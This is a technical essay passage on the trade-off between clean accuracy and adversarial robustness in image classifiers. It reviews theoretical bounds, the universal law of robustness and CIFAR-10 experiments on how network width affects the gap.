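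The required network size also depends on the strength of the attack. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measured strength by ρ, the attack's reach divided by half the smallest distance between classes, mainly for l2 attacks. When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), robust fitting needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithms. For a dataset with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, this limit is about 0.00000007, and attacks below it are far too weak to matter. For much stronger attacks, their construction needs on the order of N·d²·ρ⁴ parameters. They also found that when N is larger than d, some datasets require at least ρ²·d units in the first hidden layer. With 3,072 inputs and ρ = 1/2, that is 768 units.

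High robust accuracy is much harder to achieve on new images. Li and colleagues proved that it can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a plane separates the two classes perfectly. Their example uses a grid with K positions along each of d − 1 axes. Each grid point gets an arbitrary label, which determines whether the last coordinate places it a tiny distance above or below a plane. A classifier for unaltered inputs only has to check which side of the plane a point is on. An attacker can erase this difference, so the network has to rely on the point's position in the grid. It then has to store the labels of most of the K^(d−1) grid points, and a network with too few parameters can't represent enough different labelings to do so.

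With ten positions per axis and 3,072 inputs, the bound on the number of parameters is around 10⁵¹². This is a worst case, since natural images aren't a grid with arbitrary labels. Images also seem to vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten numbers are enough to describe an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the required number of parameters grows exponentially with roughly k instead of the number of inputs, d.

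Even then, growth might help very little. The largest of Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNets is 53 times the size of the smallest. If each additional dimension doubled the number of parameters needed, that increase would be enough for only five or six more dimensions, and a network that fell short by 20 dimensions would need about a million times as many parameters.

All these bounds concern accuracy under attack, not how much clean accuracy a network loses when it is trained for robustness but is too small to achieve it. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) showed that this loss could be zero. The paper assumes well-separated classes and a vanilla network of moderate size that is accurate on new images. Its construction leaves the network's output unchanged almost everywhere, but gives any input within the attack's reach of a training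 image that image's label. This takes on the order of N·d additional parameters. The resulting network classifies every training image correctly under attack and keeps practically the same clean accuracy, but it is still easy to fool on new images.

So the matched gap could close at an achievable size without the network becoming usefully robust. If larger networks increasingly met the training objective by memorising the training images, their clean accuracy would recover but their robust accuracy on test images would stay low.

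Li and Li also proved that training can end in this state. On artificial data made of one informative patch and one or more patches of noise, a small convolutional network first learned part of the useful signal and then memorised the noise. In their simulation, it correctly classified all the attacked training examples and 98.5% of clean new examples, but only 17.5% of new examples under attack. Real networks show a milder version of this. When Li and Li trained WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked training images rose from 64.2% at width 1 to 99.6% at width 10. Such networks typically reach about 50% robust accuracy on test images, so a good deal of what they learn applies to new images, but memorisation becomes easier as they widen.

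### The universal law of robustness

The product of examples and input values also appears in the universal law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021. The law is about smoothness, measured by the Lipschitz constant. This is the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input, with distance measured in a straight line. When it is small, a slight alteration can't move the output far. For a function with p parameters that fits n noisy training points with d input values each, the law, as restated by Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, is:

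$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p}}$$

The sign ≳ omits constant and logarithmic factors. Because the labels are partly random, even the best possible predictor makes some error, called the noise level. The margin η is how far the function's average squared error on the training points falls below that level, so a positive η means the function has fitted some of the noise.

The result also assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

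The proof compares the number of available functions with the chance that any one of them fits the noise:

1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d over typical inputs.
2. To fit the noise, these small variations must line up with n independent random errors. Up to constants in the exponent, the chance of this is at most exp(−n·d·η²/L²).
3. A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably from each other, ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about n·d·η²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

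To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with the dataset, a network therefore needs about n·d parameters, while about n are enough to fit the points if the function need not be smooth. For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million. The square root in the law is 5.1 for the smallest WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 6 million parameters, and 0.7 for the largest, with 316 million. For ImageNet at the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, n·d is about 200 billion, roughly a thousand times the number of parameters in ConvNeXt-L.

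These figures show how the bound changes with size, but they aren't thresholds for real networks. Peter's version states every constant, and its right-hand side is divided by 512 even before accounting for the logarithms, so the bound excludes almost nothing at these sizes.

The size requirement is close to exact for two-layer piecewise-linear networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for these networks, up to a logarithmic factor, with no limit on the size of the weights. A smooth fit to n noisy points needs roughly n hidden units, each with d incoming weights. Shmalo also constructed a smooth network with 2n units that fits the points when they are well separated in high dimension. For three-layer networks, the law does need a limit on the weights, because Bubeck and Sellke found such networks with enormous weights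 that break it.

The law is consistent with the matched gap shrinking as networks grow, but doesn't predict it, because the law doesn't include clean accuracy on new images. A network below the required size has to give up either smoothness or its fit to the noise, and fitting noise doesn't improve accuracy on new images. Reaching the required size doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a result that random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, remain fragile however large they become.

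### Extensions to attacks and classifiers

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry, so Wu, Huang and Zhang removed that assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). They proved that, for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant must grow at least like n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, which is a very weak constraint. It also doesn't depend on p, so this part of the requirement is the same for networks of every size.

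*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects this bound to performance under attack. If a smooth function fits some of the noise, its average loss under attack must be higher on new data than on the training data. The paper uses this to derive a bound on the Lipschitz constant. The bound again grows like n^(1/d) when all functions of a given smoothness are considered together. When only functions with small errors are considered, it also depends on how far the attacker can move an input. These results are for squared error and, like the bound they build on, do not involve the number of parameters, so they give no reason to expect the matched gap to change with model size.

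A Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all of a network's output scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes. They assume isoperimetry, and that even the best classifier in the family makes some errors. If d is large and a classifier's training error is below that unavoidable level, its average distance can't be much more than a multiple of √(p/(nd)). A classifier that fits its noisy training data and keeps a constant average distance therefore needs about n·d parameters, as in the original law. If images lie on a suitable low-dimensional surface, d can be the dimension of that surface. For MNIST, with 60,000 training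 images and about ten dimensions, this reduces n·d from 47 million to 600,000.

This version is closer to robust accuracy because it deals with decisions. It limits the distance for a classifier that fits its training data, but it does not compare the clean accuracy of a robust network with that of a vanilla one, so it is still not a result about the gap.

von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The average distance increased with width, as the theory suggests. These were vanilla networks, though, and an increase in their average distance can be far too small to protect them against the usual attacks.

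On CIFAR-10 the increase levelled off in the wider networks. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that even the most accurate possible classifier has a limited average distance to its decision boundary, and that increasing this distance would make it less accurate. But their fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, far below the best possible accuracy, so the levelling-off may instead reflect the limits of the architecture. Still, if the most accurate classifier for a task is itself fragile, some trade-off will remain however large the network is.

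## Would a trade-off remain for a network of unlimited size?

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task and proved that no classifier, however large, can be both very accurate and robust on it.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y in this task is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of each input is strong, equal to y with probability p (say 95%) and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

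With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The sign of the features' average matches it 99.9% of the time, because the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and so typically lies three standard deviations from zero on the label's side.

The attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here. That is too little to affect the strong feature, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label. The extra layer that removed the trade-off in Nakkiran's first task wouldn't help here, because even a larger network couldn't detect the attack.

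The proof needs only two error rates. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is

$$\delta = p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2$$

An attacked input whose strong feature is right looks like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier assigns such inputs to the other class unless it makes an error, so it gets the attacked input right only at the rate e₂. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked input whose strong feature is wrong right at the rate e₁. Since p is at least one half,

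$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; p\,e_2 + (1-p)\,e_1 \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 95%, the factor in front of δ is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

A rule that uses only the strong feature achieves the last row. Full robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points on this task, regardless of the number of parameters or the amount of training data. This happens because the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. To classify those inputs correctly, a classifier has to rely on the weak features over the strong one, and the attacker can then create the same disagreement on the other 95%.

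Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data, using linear classifiers that tell the digit 5 from the digit 7. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most informative pixels, then added less informative pixels, which raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. So fragile features help a linear classifier on this pair of digits, but a more complex classifier might not need them.

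### Overlapping classes

No classifier can be perfect on this task because the two classes overlap, and every input could have come from either one. Kumano (2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that overlap causes a permanent loss in a much wider family of tasks.

Each of Kumano's tasks has two classes with normal distributions of the same shape and opposite means. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. It reads some labelled examples in its prompt and then classifies a new input, which an attacker may move by a limited straight-line distance. If the features are uncorrelated, the best rule for unaltered inputs and the best rule under attack give feature i these weights:

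$$w_i^{\text{clean}} = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i}, \qquad w_i^{\text{robust}} = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

Here μᵢ is the feature's mean for the class +1, λᵢ is its variance, and τ is a positive number that grows with how much the attacker can change an input. When all informative features have the same variance, the two sets of weights are proportional, so the two rules make the same decisions and there is no trade-off. When at least two of these variances differ, the robust rule makes more errors on unaltered inputs.

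Suppose there are two features. Feature A has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, feature B has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker can move an input by 0.3. The formulas then give:

| Rule | Weight of B relative to A | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for unaltered inputs | 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Best under attack | 0.84 | 87.8% | 78.0% |

Feature B is precise, but the attacker can easily reverse it. Relying on it less costs 10.9 points of clean accuracy.

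Kumano proved that adversarial training reaches this best robust rule in the limit of infinitely many training tasks and examples per task, so the loss of clean accuracy remains. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible parameters, that the attacker can't cancel the mean completely, and that the transformer has at least one layer for each distinct variance among the informative features. In the two-feature example, this minimum is two layers, and adding more leaves the loss at 10.9 points.

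Kumano also trained standard six-layer transformers to distinguish between pairs of image classes that were absent from the training data. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on the Tiny ImageNet dataset and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. The 3.4-point drop on Caltech-256 is about as large as the variation between runs. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show how the drop in accuracy changes with depth.

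A permanent loss may still be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, considered all possible classifiers for two classes and bounded how far adversarial training moves the boundary between the classes from that of the most accurate classifier. The distance is at most a constant times √ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. The theorem requires that the classes' probability densities are continuous, and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary.

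Close to the boundary, the two classes are almost equally likely, so shifting it slightly adds few errors. For a smooth boundary and small ε, the additional error should be roughly proportional to the square of ε. In the two-feature example, reducing the attacker's reach from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the accuracy loss from 10.9 points to 0.4.

Real networks also lose less accuracy when the attack is weaker, though the loss shrinks more slowly. Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, and it reached 92.2% clean accuracy. The robust versions scored 2.6 points lower for ε = 2/255, 5.7 points lower for 4/255 and 12.6 points lower for 8/255, so the gap roughly doubled each time ε doubled.

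The constants in Morris and colleagues' theorem typically grow with the number of input values, so for an image with 3,072 input values the guarantee may be too loose to rule anything out. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out a trade-off in a task with 10,000 weak features. Morris and colleagues also have a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it needs grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ images.

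### Do real image classes overlap?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied to Tsipras and colleagues that image classes don't overlap. They measured the smallest distance between two images of different classes in four datasets. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges many ImageNet categories into a few broad ones, such as dog and bird.

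| Dataset | Attack limit ε | Combined reach of two attacks, 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Two attacked images can coincide only if the originals are within 2ε of each other, and in every dataset the smallest distance is larger than that. On CIFAR-10 it is 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, while two attacks of 8 steps each can bridge only 16. (Yang and colleagues left out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.)

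If the same holds for all possible images, assigning each image to the class with the nearest possible member gives a perfect robust classifier. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in image classification.

The argument is weakest where it moves from measured images to all possible images. Suppose someone draws 50,000 examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features. With so many features, any two examples with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one. That is over 60 times ε, whereas the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is about 7 times ε. The sample would pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, although no accurate and robust classifier exists for the task. Yang and colleagues rightly point out that the classes in that task aren't separated,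 since a normal distribution has no outer limit, but nobody could discover this by measuring distances in a sample of realistic size.

They acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible images, but they expect close pairs to be at least too rare to appear in a test set. Even so, the robust classifier in their proof needs the distance to every possible cat, not just to the cats in the training set. The measurements don't show whether a new cat is closer to a known cat than to a known dog, so they don't show that anyone could build such a classifier from 50,000 images.

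The choice of datasets also helps the argument. Restricted ImageNet puts 118 kinds of dog into one class, so it can't be used to test whether two similar breeds are separated. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), one reviewer objected that real-world classes are never so well separated, because lighting varies and objects hide one another. The reviewer raised the score after the authors explained that they meant the classifier as a theoretical device.

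The measurements make it plausible that the loss of accuracy on these benchmarks is avoidable, and larger networks seem to avoid it on MNIST. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST, using both standard training and TRADES with a weight of 6. TRADES lowered the smaller network's clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%, while the larger network had 99.6% with TRADES and 99.5% with standard training.

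On CIFAR-10 the loss appeared almost entirely on new images:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |

Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy by 0.2 points on the training images and 10.3 points on the test images. The network was large enough to fit the training images, most of them robustly, so a lack of capacity to fit them can't explain the drop in test accuracy.

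### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that a robust classifier can need more training examples than an accurate one by a factor that grows with d, the number of input values. Kumano obtained a similar result for examples in a transformer's prompt. When the attacker can cancel nearly all of the difference between the classes, one example is enough for good clean accuracy, but good robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to √d.

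Suppose two classes in 3,072 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the mean of each lies about 55 units from the boundary halfway between them. A classifier estimates the direction of the mean by averaging N labelled examples. Unaltered inputs lie so far from the boundary that even a badly tilted boundary separates them. But if an attacker can move an input about 53 units, only about 2 units of that distance remain. A slight tilt can use those up, so the estimated direction has to be very precise.

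| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 28% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 75% |
| 55 | practically 100% | 93% |
| 500 | practically 100% | 97% |
| Unlimited | practically 100% | 98% |

In this example, a shortage of data lowers only robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that a shortage can also cause robust training to increase error on unaltered inputs, even when the best predictor makes no errors on unaltered or attacked inputs. They studied linear regression without noise. A small invented case shows how this happens.

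Let the true rule be y = x₁ + 2x₂, with a third input x₃ that has no effect. The training set contains one example, the input (1, 0, 0) with the value 1. Many rules fit it, and ordinary regression, in the version that prefers small coefficients, picks y = x₁. Robust training adds an altered copy, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), whose correct value is still 1. The rule with the smallest coefficients that fits both is y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. It is closer to the truth about x₂ but wrong about x₃. If x₂ has a variance of 1 in new data and x₃ a variance of 9, the mistake about x₃ matters more:

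| Training | Coefficients of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | Mean squared error on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| With the altered copy | 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| Robust self-training | 1, 1.8, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| True rule | 1, 2, 0 | 0 |

The altered copy is correctly labeled and the true rule fits it perfectly, yet the error on unaltered inputs more than doubles. With enough varied examples, ordinary and robust training would both produce the true rule, and the trade-off would disappear. A more flexible model wouldn't help, because the linear model can already represent the true rule.

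Robust self-training uses unlabelled data for the same purpose. An ordinary model first assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to additional inputs, and the robust model then trains on these as well. In the linear case, the method considers all rules that fit the original and altered examples and chooses the one whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this rule's error on unaltered inputs never exceeds the ordinary model's. The proof assumes noiseless labels, so it doesn't extend to tasks with overlapping classes.

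They also varied the amount of training data for neural networks, and adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less as the training set grew. Adding robust self-training brought the error on these images below that of the ordinary network. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that the loss of accuracy appeared as the training set grew. Both patterns could be parts of a single curve, on which adversarial training raises accuracy when data is scarce, lowers it with moderate amounts of data, and stops lowering it with more. The curves of Tsipras and colleagues end at the full size of the standard datasets, so they don't rule this out.

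*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and it stresses the amount of training data. Its evidence comes mainly from networks with a strict limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes. For these networks, one can calculate a guaranteed minimum robust accuracy without running attacks. Leaderboard results for ImageNet are weak evidence about the effect of data, because 29 of the 30 robust networks in Bunzel's collection had no additional training data. CIFAR-10 provides a much better test, because researchers have trained networks for it with millions of generated images.

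### When extra parameters hurt

If data are the limiting factor, a larger network might even be less robust, because it has more ways to fit the same examples. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, found this effect in random-features regression, which uses a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. They let the numbers of examples, input values and parameters grow in fixed proportions so they could calculate the exact error under attack after adversarial training. That error can rise again when the network has too many parameters relative to the data.

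Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied networks so wide that their internal features barely change during training. They found that if ordinary training on noisy measurements of a smooth function continues until such a network fits every measurement exactly, its expected error under attack grows without limit as the dataset grows.

The reason is that the network reproduces the noise at each training point near a new input, and the attacker can move the input to the point with the largest noise. The largest noise is typically about 2.5 standard deviations among 100 points within reach and nearly 4 among 10,000, so more training data increase the danger here. The error on unaltered inputs can stay small because the function may jump to the noisy values only in tiny regions around the training points.

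Stopping the training early prevents this. Hou and colleagues proved that the early-stopped network achieves the best possible rate for the expected squared error under attack, which is, up to constants,

$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

Here r is the attacker's reach, n is the number of examples, d is the number of input values, and s measures how smooth the true function is. The second term disappears as n grows, but the first remains because the true function itself changes within the attacker's reach. The network that fails and the one that succeeds are equally wide, so the harm in this setting comes from fitting the noise rather than from size itself.

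These results may not carry over to adversarially trained image classifiers, for several reasons. Deep networks learn their features, whereas the features in both theories stay fixed or nearly fixed. A small spike in the output increases the error of a regression but changes a classification only if it pushes the output across the boundary between classes. Image labels are also less noisy than the measurements in these models. The robust accuracy of the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained kept improving with size, provided that data and training grew too. Neither theory gives the matched gap in clean accuracy, so even where extra parameters raise the error under attack, the gap needn't widen.

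### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the matched gap should change if a single explanation accounts for all of it. The last row covers robust accuracy instead, because the theories behind it make no prediction about the gap.

| Explanation | Only size grows | Only data grow | Both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Shrinks, and closes if the required size is within reach | Stays | Shrinks, and closes if the required size is within reach |
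| Overlapping classes | Levels off above zero | Levels off above zero | Levels off above zero |
| Too little data | Stays | Shrinks towards zero if the network is large enough | Shrinks towards zero |
| Too many parameters for the data | Robust accuracy eventually falls | Robust accuracy recovers, unless the network fits the noise | Depends on the ratio of parameters to examples |

If the gap stops shrinking as networks grow but the dataset stays fixed, the cause may be overlapping classes or too little data. Training the largest networks on more data would help distinguish between these explanations.

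## What happens on CIFAR-10 when only the network grows?

If small networks lose accuracy because they lack capacity, the matched gap should shrink as the network grows and the training images stay the same. The main experiments of this kind on CIFAR-10 date from 2017 to 2021. Only the earliest includes results for a vanilla network of each size.

### One network at two widths

Mądry and colleagues began with MNIST and a network that had two filters (small pattern detectors) in its first layer, four in its second, and 64 units in its third. They doubled these numbers repeatedly, using attacks with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under PGD training, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image, which is right for about one digit in ten, while ordinary training made networks of the same size accurate. At 16 times the initial width, clean accuracy was 99.2% with ordinary training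 and 98.8% with PGD training, a gap of 0.4 points.

For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network and a version with ten times as many filters in its main layers, which gives it roughly a hundred times as many parameters. They trained each one normally and with PGD at ε = 8/255:

| | Narrow network | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, vanilla | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 87.3% |
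| Matched gap in points | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Errors multiplied by | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| PGD-trained network's accuracy under PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Widening raised the vanilla network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the robust network's by 7.9, so the gap shrank by 5.4 points. The error ratio also fell, but only slightly. The wide network was also a little more robust, so a weaker defence doesn't explain its smaller gap.

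There is only one accuracy for each of the four networks, so some of the change could be due to chance. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) later trained one WideResNet ten times and got a clean accuracy of 84.85% ± 1.20. If the 1.20 is a standard deviation, and vanilla networks vary by about 0.3 points, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, roughly a third of the 5.4-point fall.

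The wide network fit the attacked training images much better than the narrow one. The narrow network's average loss on them ended at 1.11, which corresponds to giving the correct class a typical probability of 33%. The wide network's loss was 0.02, or 98%, yet its accuracy on attacked test images was only 2.1 points higher. This is consistent with Li and Li's account that larger networks memorise the attacked training images.

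Widening the network greatly reduced the gap only when the training attack was strong enough that resisting it required real robustness. With the weaker one-step attack, the gap went from 5.3 points to 4.9 and the error ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.0. PGD reduced the accuracy of these networks to zero. The one-step attack changes images in such a regular way that a network can learn to infer the label from the changes, and the wide network classified 95.1% of images attacked in this way correctly but only 90.3% of unaltered ones.

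Mądry and colleagues explained the effect geometrically. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the small squares around them, which show how far an attacker can move each point. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to be more complicated, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

Recent measurements make this picture less certain. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how much the boundary bends close to CIFAR-10 test images and found that adversarial training makes it flatter. Both findings can be true, since a boundary may be flat near each image and still wind between images. The measurements also cover only images that the networks classify correctly, which may lie in the simpler regions.

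### Twelve sizes without a vanilla baseline

Gowal and colleagues later varied depth and width together. They trained WideResNets of twelve sizes, from 36 million to about 260 million parameters, on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, which they measured with a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack:

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
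|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 84.9% / 50.8% | 86.9% / 51.8% | 86.9% / 51.8% |
| 34 | 86.4% / 51.2% | 86.4% / 51.1% | 87.3% / 52.9% |
| 40 | 86.3% / 51.9% | 86.9% / 52.2% | 86.6% / 53.2% |
| 46 | 86.0% / 52.0% | 86.7% / 52.7% | 87.2% / 53.2% |

Robust accuracy rises by about 2.4 points from the smallest network to the largest, ten times the variation between runs. Clean accuracy changes much less regularly. The four networks of width 20 average 1.1 points more than the four of width 10. The figure for the smallest network is an average over ten, but each of the others comes from a single network, the more robust of two on held-out images. Since the standard deviation is 1.2 points per network, the difference between the two widths could easily be chance. Depth makes even less difference, about 0.4 points between 28 and 46 layers.

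The table has no vanilla networks, so we can only estimate roughly how the gap changed. A vanilla WideResNet-28-10 misclassifies about 4 in 100 images, so doubling its width would have to remove more than a quarter of its errors to also raise its accuracy by 1.1 points. In the 2017 experiment, widening the vanilla network tenfold removed about a third of its errors. The gap therefore probably shrank a little over this range, but by less than a point.

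Gowal and colleagues also trained their largest network, WideResNet-70-16 (267 million parameters), with a different recipe that combines TRADES, a smoother activation function and averaging of the parameters during training. It reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 57.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.6% and 56.9% for WideResNet-34-20 (186 million parameters) trained with the same recipe. The larger network therefore gained a third of a point of robust accuracy and lost a third of a point of clean accuracy, which is well within the noise for clean accuracy. Both networks have lower clean accuracy than the plain WideResNet-34-20 in the table (87.3%) because the new recipe favours robustness, so a graph of all three would show clean accuracy falling with size partly because of the change in recipe.

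With the same 500,000 unlabelled photographs added at every network size, doubling the width raised clean accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, a smaller gain than without them.

### Are wider networks less stable?

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that widening a network lowered the ordinary loss in the TRADES objective but worsened its other term, which penalises instability. To study this, they measured perturbation stability, the share of images on which no permitted alteration changes the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

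They trained WideResNet-34 at three widths with six different weights on the stability term (the quantity 1/λ in the TRADES formula), three times each. Here are the results for the customary weight of 6 and for the weight that gave each width its best robust accuracy under PGD:

| Width | Weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% |
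| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 48.0% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 55.6% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% |

At a fixed weight, clean accuracy rises with width and stability falls. Wu and colleagues traced this to the local Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the loss changes within the attacker's reach. If K is that constant, an attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most εK:

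$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\left[L(f(x'),y)-L(f(x),y)\right]\;\le\;\epsilon K, \qquad K = O\left(\sqrt{mH}\right)$$

Here m is the number of units in each layer and H is the number of layers. They proved the second formula for fully connected networks so wide that training barely changes their parameters. Widening such a network tenfold multiplies the bound by about 3.2, but because it is an upper bound, this doesn't prove that wider networks are less stable. As a check, they recorded the steepest gradient that the attack encountered during training, and it was generally larger in wider WideResNets.

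Most of the fall in stability between widths 1 and 10 can be explained more simply by the wide network making fewer mistakes. In the paper's own figures, with a weight of 6, the narrow network keeps its answer on 63% of the images it classifies correctly and on 91% of those it gets wrong. PGD tries to push the network away from the correct label, so it probably has little effect on an answer that is already wrong. The wide network has fewer of these easy cases. On the images it classifies correctly, it keeps its answer 64% of the time, slightly more often than the narrow one. This share falls only between widths 5 and 10, by less than a point.

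The practical advice holds up better than the theory. Researchers had often chosen the weight on a small network and reused it on a large one, but the best weight doubles between widths 1 and 10. Testing every weight on a wide network is expensive, so Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization. It works in three steps:

1. Find the best weight for a thin network by trial. In their example, this was 6.
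2. Record how large the ordinary loss is relative to the stability term at the end of that training, here 30 times as large.
3. While training the wide network, raise the weight whenever the ratio is below 30 and lower it whenever the ratio is above.

For WideResNet-34-10, the weight settled at 16.4 and robust accuracy reached 56.5%. Trying six weights by hand gave 56.4% and took nearly four times as long.

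### The gap for TRADES, with borrowed baselines

Wu and colleagues' results are good evidence that the trade-off itself improves with width. Raising the weight from 6 to 18 lowers the narrow network's clean accuracy by 6.1 points and slightly lowers its robust accuracy. The widest network loses 2.7 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.2 points of robust accuracy. With a weight of 9, the networks of widths 5 and 10 both have 55.3% robust accuracy, but the wider one has 84.1% clean accuracy compared with 82.8% for the narrower one, a difference several times the variation between runs.

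Their table includes no vanilla networks. However, the two networks that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017 are nearly the same as WideResNet-34 at widths 1 and 10, so their vanilla accuracies of 92.7% and 95.2% can stand in for the missing ones. (Zhang and colleagues' 95.3% for a vanilla WideResNet-34-10 agrees well with the second.) This gives three more estimates of the gap:

| Robust training | Gap, width 1 | Gap, width 10 | Error ratio, width 1 | Error ratio, width 10 |
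|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2017 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| PGD, 2020 | 15.4 | 9.6 | 3.11 | 3.00 |
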